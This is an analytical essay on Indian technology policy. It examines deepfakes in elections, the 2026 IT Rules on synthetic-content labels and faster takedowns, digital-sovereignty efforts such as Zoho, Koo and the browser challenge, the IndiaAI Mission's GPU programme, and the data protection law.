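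None of this shows that AI changed the result in 2024. The fact-checkers at BOOM and AltNews reported that only a small part of the falsehoods they exposed during the general election involved synthetic media. This is a rough measure, since fact-checkers choose what to check and cannot see most private messages, but the flood of deepfakes that people had feared would have shown up in it. GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, also thought the immediate impact of AI content from hostile states might be limited. Waghre accepts the low numbers and says that the persuasive effect of synthetic media in India remains unclear.

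Waghre disagrees about what the low numbers mean. He thinks the parties held back in 2024 because the tools and their own skills were limited, and that they would use more synthetic media as the tools improved. The refusal to pledge and the posts of 2025 fit this view. So does AltNews' report of an increase after the general election, though AltNews gave no figures. Another explanation is that old videos with false captions cost less and worked well enough. In that case, better tools would change the style of propaganda more than its amount. Testing these explanations would require counts of all misleading political posts over several elections, which Waghre's examples cannot provide because he picked them for being notable.

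Most of the harms Waghre describes are more gradual than a stolen election. Divisive messages become a normal part of politics, and people find it harder to tell real from synthetic and grow desensitised to both. He offers almost no remedy. He expects regulation to be ineffective at best and otherwise "selective and stifling", and he thinks detection technology will not help while parties and institutions want to exploit the problem. His position is consistent but bleak, and it does not help a voter who receives a fake clip.

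### The labelling rules

MeitY published draft amendments to the IT Rules on 22 October 2025, two days before the commission's third advisory. The draft would have required a label covering at least 10 per cent of the visual display. Waghre mostly reports other people's objections: the definition of synthetic content was too broad, the fixed percentage was arbitrary, generative AI services might not be intermediaries, and vague standards would lead companies to remove lawful material in advance.

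The ministry met some of these objections in the final rules, which it issued on 10 February 2026 and brought into force ten days later. Synthetically generated information now means audio or visual material created or altered by computer so that it appears real and is indistinguishable from an actual person or event. Text, routine editing and document preparation fall outside the definition, according to Mondaq's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026*. The answer that started the Gemini dispute would therefore need no label. The rules require a "prominent" label instead of the 10 per cent one, and platforms must add traceable metadata where they can. They must also use automated tools or other technical measures to stop users from making or sharing synthetic content that violates any law.

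The same amendment cut the time limit for removing unlawful content from 36 hours to three, and the limit is not confined to AI-generated content. Platforms also have two hours instead of 24 to deal with complaints about sensitive matters such as nudity or impersonation. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, objected that the ministry had widened intermediaries' duties for all content and given companies only ten days to prepare.

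The government's reasons are easy to follow. A minister told Parliament in August 2026 that labels let people recognise synthetic material before it deceives them, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). Singh (2026) reports in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* that officials also say 36 hours was too long once a post had gone viral. They are plainly right about fake nude images, since most of the damage happens on the first day.

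In April 2026 MeitY proposed going further by requiring the label to stay visible throughout a video, not only in its opening seconds, ThePrint reports. It does not seem to have finalised that change by early December. In November officials said they were considering two more changes. One would withdraw safe harbour from social media platforms that use algorithms to rank or promote posts, which would need an amendment to the IT Act. The other would let people ask platforms directly to remove deepfakes of themselves. At present most such removals require a police complaint or a court order, an official told Business Standard (*Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms*, 2026). That is surprising, because nine months earlier the government had given platforms two hours to act on complaints about impersonation. Either the complaint route is not working or the official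 overlooked it.

### A satirical video under the rules

If a comedian posts a realistic AI video of a chief minister opening a new bridge that then falls into the river, the video counts as synthetically generated information because it looks like a real event. The labelling rules would not apply to a cartoon of the same joke. There appears to be no exception for satire, so the comedian has to label the video, but this is a small burden. Viewers can still enjoy the joke, and the label makes it harder to claim that the video deceived anyone. The objection that the rules stifle speech is therefore weak when applied to labelling alone.

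It is much stronger on takedowns. The chief minister's office could complain of impersonation, which would start the two-hour limit, or the police could send a notice through the Sahyog portal alleging that the video is unlawful, which would start the three-hour limit. Someone at the platform must then decide whether a joke about a bridge, possibly in a language they do not read, is impersonation or defamation under Indian law. The platform loses one post if it wrongly removes the video but may lose its safe harbour if it wrongly keeps it, so most companies would remove it. If the government withdrew safe harbour from platforms that rank posts, those platforms would have a reason to remove the video before anyone complained.

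This follows from the wording of the rules and the incentives they create, but the wording cannot show how often it happens. Surya and Usmani report in *Blocked, never told why* that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, up from 28,000 in the same period a year earlier. The timing is consistent with the new limits, which took effect in February. But the figure covers every kind of content, and there is no breakdown to show how much of the increase is satire and how much is scams.

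The comedian would at least have a better chance of learning what happened than a year ago. On 2 December 2026, news broke of a MeitY advisory asking platforms to share takedown notices, including the alleged violation, with affected users, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). The advisory does not cover blocking orders under section 69A, and unless MeitY has made its advisories binding, a platform could ignore it for the reason Sinha gave in 2024.

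Waghre also predicted that enforcement would be selective, and the election cases are more useful for assessing this than the text of the rules. In the same month, Modi praised a dancing video of himself and the Kolkata police threatened people over one of Banerjee. FairPlanet reports that a few months earlier, a young man in Tamil Nadu was under arrest for sharing a satirical AI video about a former chief minister. These cases predate the labelling rules, but a label would probably not have helped, because the police were not complaining that viewers had been fooled. A handful of cases cannot establish how common such treatment is, but they show that the response to a joke can depend on whom it depicts.

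The Maharashtra audio clips are the best example in favour of the government's shorter time limit. The BJP posted them at around eleven the night before voting. Under the old limit, a platform that received a notice at midnight could have left them up until after the polls closed. Under the new one, it would have had to remove unlawful clips before most people woke up. But the limit applies only after somebody sends a notice or an order, and the commission, which already had its own three-hour rule, is not known to have sent one.

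## What earlier state projects suggest about sovereign AI and data protection

The Indian government both promotes and restricts technology, and Waghre asks who gains power in each case. Waghre (2025), in *India's Search for Digital Sovereignty*, argues that when a state takes power from foreign technology companies, that power does not automatically go to citizens and may instead go to the state or to domestic firms that ministers favour. Waghre would rather "dissipate dominance, in general", so that no company or government, Indian or foreign, has so much control over what people do online.

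The article followed months of friction between India and the United States over tariffs and Russian oil. In his Independence Day speech on 15 August 2025, Modi said that Indians were working on the world's platforms and urged young people to build their own. Several ministers then began recommending *swadeshi*, or Indian-made, software.

### Nayara Energy and the case for Indian suppliers

On 22 July 2025 Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored access and blamed an automated compliance system, but told the court that it could not guarantee continued service.

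The Nayara case is the strongest argument for sovereignty in the article. India had not sanctioned Nayara, yet a decision by European officials cut the Indian refiner off from software it used every day. Waghre accepts that relying on technology India does not control makes the country vulnerable. An Indian supplier would have been less exposed to European sanctions, although one with many European customers might also have hesitated to serve Nayara. An Indian supplier would also have been more exposed to orders from Delhi, which would probably matter a great deal to a news site, though little to a refinery.

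### Zoho, Koo and the browser challenge

Many of the ministers' recommendations were for Zoho, an Indian firm that sells office software. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of MeitY, announced in September 2025 that he was switching to Zoho's documents suite. The education ministry told its officers to use Zoho's applications in a memorandum titled "Strengthening Digital Sovereignty", and the home minister moved to Zoho's email in October. The Hindu reported that the central government had moved the email of 1.2 million employees to Zoho's platform. Zoho had taken part in a tender in 2023, so it was not favoured simply for being Indian, but Waghre is right to ask what users gain when one large supplier replaces another.

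Waghre's main worry is Arattai, Zoho's alternative to WhatsApp. In October 2025 it did not offer end-to-end encryption for text messages, which lets only the sender and recipient read them, though Zoho promised to add it. Zoho's founder wrote that any company promising to protect "a secret rebel against their own government" was making a false promise. This is largely fair as a matter of law, since companies have to obey valid orders, but encryption limits what they can hand over. Indians who switched from WhatsApp to Arattai that autumn left an American company's service but lost this protection for their text messages.

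Koo, an Indian alternative to Twitter, shows that official support may not be enough for a domestic platform to succeed. Government departments and ministers opened accounts there in 2021, during a dispute with Twitter over posts about farmers' protests, but Koo never replaced Twitter as a place for political discussion. It suspended operations in mid-2024. A social network is worth joining only if other people are there, and ministers could not ensure that others would join by opening accounts themselves.

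The Indian Web Browser Development Challenge, which MeitY announced in August 2023, is a more troubling example because its pursuit of sovereignty could have made users less safe. Browsers rely on certifying authorities to vouch that a website is what it appears to be. If an authority vouches for an impostor, the impostor can pose as the real site and read what users send. MeitY required entrants to trust an Indian authority whose certificates Google's and Microsoft's browsers had revoked in 2014, after it was found to have issued unauthorised certificates for Google domains. The authority may have improved since then, but browser makers should be free to judge that for themselves.

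The results were also less home-made than the name suggested. Waghre reports that critics accused two of the three winners of rebranding existing code, and Zoho, the overall winner, of violating licensing terms. The complaint is about presenting open code as new or ignoring its conditions, not about reusing it, which is normal and often sensible.

### Ways to disperse power

Waghre suggests alternatives such as free and open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect, change and run. A refiner that ran open-source office software on its own machines would not need Microsoft's permission to keep working. Kailash Nadh, a co-founder of the FOSS United Foundation, which promotes such software in India, argues that the country must publicly acknowledge and invest in it.

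Decentralised social networks spread accounts over many servers with different owners, so a user who dislikes one operator can move to another. Middleware is third-party software that sits between a user and a platform, for example to rank or filter posts by rules the user has chosen. Neither has received much attention in India's policy debates.

Waghre concedes that none of this is a complete solution and that dispersing power may have new consequences. A small volunteer-run server, for example, can be badly moderated or shut down. He also thinks that online problems need remedies well beyond technology. The article is much clearer about where power should not go than about who would maintain the alternatives, which matters because someone has to run the email of 1.2 million civil servants.

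Competition law is another way to reduce dominance. India's draft Digital Competition Bill would have imposed duties on the largest digital companies before any abuse occurred (*ex ante* regulation). In August 2025 the Ministry of Corporate Affairs said it needed more market studies first. Waghre discloses that he made a submission on the bill. In it, he called for further study of the approach and questioned whether the competition regulator had the resources to enforce it. IFF's own comments, filed in May 2024 while Waghre was in charge, also criticised India's data protection law as inadequate, according to the IFF (2024) summary.

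His caution is consistent with his doubts about other regulators, but it leaves fewer ways to achieve what he wants. The government has dropped two taxes aimed at foreign digital companies, a 2 per cent levy on e-commerce in 2024 and a 6 per cent levy on online advertising in 2025. Ministers were promoting Indian software while easing pressure on its American competitors, so *swadeshi* was not a settled economic policy.

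### The IndiaAI Mission

Waghre notes that the meaning of "sovereign AI" depends on the context. It can mean national control over chips, data, models or skilled people. The central government's main effort is the IndiaAI Mission, launched in March 2024. Its budget is ₹10,372 crore, or roughly $1.2 billion, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Mission strengthens AI driven governance through collaboration and innovation* lists seven parts, including computing power, Indian foundation models, applications and training.

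The computing part is the most developed. Companies supply GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and researchers, startups and government bodies rent them through a common portal. A policy brief from the Indian Institute of Science's Centre for Society and Policy (2026), which Amazon Web Services helped to fund, puts the price of high-end chips at about ₹150 an hour. Subsidies of up to 40 per cent can bring the cheapest chips down to about ₹70. International cloud companies charge $3.67 to $4.10 an hour, or well over ₹300, for one widely used Nvidia chip.

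The Mission passed its original target of 10,000 GPUs, reaching more than 34,000 by May 2025 and 38,000 by that October, according to *Transforming India with AI* (2025) from PIB, the government's press office. ORF America's *Impact, Development, and Deployment* reports that Vaishnaw later announced plans for another 20,000.

The published totals do not show how much the IndiaAI Mission's GPUs are used. By November 2025 the Mission had allocated 22,754 of them, about 60 per cent of October's total of 38,000. In July 2026 Vaishnaw told Parliament that 237 projects had been approved for 9.3 million GPU-hours (ANI, *IndiaAI Mission*, 2026), which all 38,000 chips running together would use up in about ten days. That figure probably leaves a lot out, because the ₹440 crore in subsidies promised by November 2025 would come to over ₹470 for each of those hours, three times the full price.

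Waghre comments only briefly on the Mission. He notes that its call for foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks, drew more than 500 proposals. Citing the journalist Shadma Shaikh, he lists shortages of multilingual data and computing power, low adoption, and disputes over how open the models should be and whether to adapt existing open-source models instead. The allocation figures suggest that there are now enough chips, though researchers may still have to wait for approval or need better ones.

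The 500 proposals show interest rather than output. By July 2026 the government had selected only 20 of them, 12 for large models and 8 for small ones, although the headline of Bose (2025), *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models*, presents the proposals as projects the Mission supports. Those selected include two language models from the startup Sarvam AI, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and a speech model from Gnani.AI.

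IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026) and *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) each report a release of more models in November. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the Mission had also produced 62 prototype applications and 20 working ones by August. This is real progress for a programme less than three years old, but the number of releases doesn't show how good the models are or whether anyone has switched to them.

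### The supporters' case

Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, compares India's position to the colonial cotton trade, in which India exported raw cotton and bought back finished cloth. In Business Today's *India’s ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI success* (2026), he says India now exports data and imports intelligence, and risks becoming a "digital colony". Sarvam benefits from the Mission, but he could still be right, because a country that only rents AI has little influence over its price, its terms or how well it handles smaller Indian languages.

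Other supporters point to India's digital public infrastructure, shared systems for identity and payments that private companies can build on. Gateway House, a foreign policy think tank in Mumbai, argues that such systems avoid the data monopolies and lock-in of private AI, and says India is offering them and low-cost AI models to more than 45 countries. This is a serious objection to Waghre's choice of examples, because his article discusses Koo and the browser challenge but not UPI, the state-backed payment system that handles billions of transactions a month. UPI succeeded as a common standard that competing apps could use, although two apps with American owners, PhonePe and Google Pay, came to handle most of its payments.

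The Mission's computing portal is more like UPI than Koo. By November 2025 its users included 62 researchers and academic institutions, 55 startups and small businesses, 42 government entities and 22 students, according to the Centre for Society and Policy. Giving cheap access to chips to a student who could never afford an American cloud service disperses power in the way Waghre wants. But the list does not show how much capacity each group received, and a company training a large model needs far more than a student.

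### How far the old projects are a guide

Waghre mentions AI alongside the earlier software projects but does not compare them in detail, and some of them are poor guides to AI. Koo failed because a social network needs many users. A chatbot can be useful to a farmer even if nobody else in the village uses it, so an Indian model could succeed with few users if it worked well in the farmer's language. The Mission also spreads its money over many projects, whereas ministers personally endorsed Koo and Zoho.

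The browser challenge is a closer match to the sovereign AI programme, because MeitY is responsible for both and both reward products for being Indian. That gives entrants a reason to exaggerate how much they built themselves. A developer could take a foreign open model, train it a little further and call the result indigenous. This might be the best use of public money, but taxpayers should know whether they are paying for an adapted model or one built from scratch. Developers could settle most doubts by publishing the model and an account of how they trained it.

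Official discretion is another reason to take the record seriously. A government committee decides all subsidies and the larger requests for chips, and its criteria include "national importance". A researcher who wanted to measure political censorship might reasonably be unsure how the committee would judge the project. The Centre for Society and Policy reports no such case, and says that the Mission publishes approved projects and their subsidies every month. That is far more open than the secret blocking orders, although the published list leaves out people who were refused or never applied.

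The older projects are least useful as a guide to hardware. An Indian company can write a browser or a messaging app without foreign permission, but the Mission's chip suppliers include Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google. ORF America suggests that the United States could help by recertifying used GPUs for export to India, which shows that India's access to chips still depends heavily on Washington. An installed chip is at least safer than the service Nayara lost, because the seller cannot normally switch it off. A company can likewise keep running an open model it has downloaded.

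Private investment could also matter more than the Mission. Google, with the Adani Group and Airtel, has announced an "AI hub" in India worth $15 billion, about twelve times the Mission's budget. Waghre observes that Indians mostly discussed it in terms of growth and innovation, perhaps because they equate physical presence with control. He is right to separate the two, because although a data centre in India gives Indian courts something to act on, its American owner must still obey American law.

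### The Delhi summit, the AI guidelines and data protection

A limited search found no statement by Waghre on the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi or the government's AI governance guidelines, and only a passing remark on India's data protection law. The India AI Impact Summit, in February 2026, drew 300,000 people, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). PMINDIA's *PM inaugurates India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) records that Modi named national sovereignty as one of five principles for AI. Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026) reports that attendees could not agree on what sovereignty meant, but that almost all of them opposed control of AI by a few dominant companies. This leaves open the outcome Waghre warns about, in which different companies, or a government, become dominant instead.

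MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) set out seven principles, including "Innovation over Restraint", and, according to PIB, provide for new institutions such as an AI Governance Group and an AI Safety Institute. Sinha (2025), in *India’s New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, objects that the plan relies largely on industry regulating itself. Three months after the guidelines, MeitY issued binding rules on labels and takedowns for synthetic content, so it has been much stricter about what people post than about how companies build AI.

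Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023, and in November 2025 the government issued the rules needed to apply it. PIB's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025) describes the framework as giving equal weight to individual rights and lawful data processing. In the sovereignty article, Waghre remarks that debates over this Act and other technology laws showed that public support had not always swayed the government, but he does not discuss the Act's contents.

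Two of the Act's exemptions affect AI. Hogan Lovells' *India’s Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 brought into force* explains that the Act gives government bodies wide exemptions, including for national security and public order, and broadly exempts personal data that has been publicly disclosed. If a woman posts her name, employer and photograph on a public profile, an AI company can probably train on them without asking her, whether the company is in Bangalore or California. If a friend posts the same photograph without her agreement, she has a better claim, because the exemption covers only data that people disclose themselves or that the law requires someone to disclose, but she would still have to find out that a company had used it.
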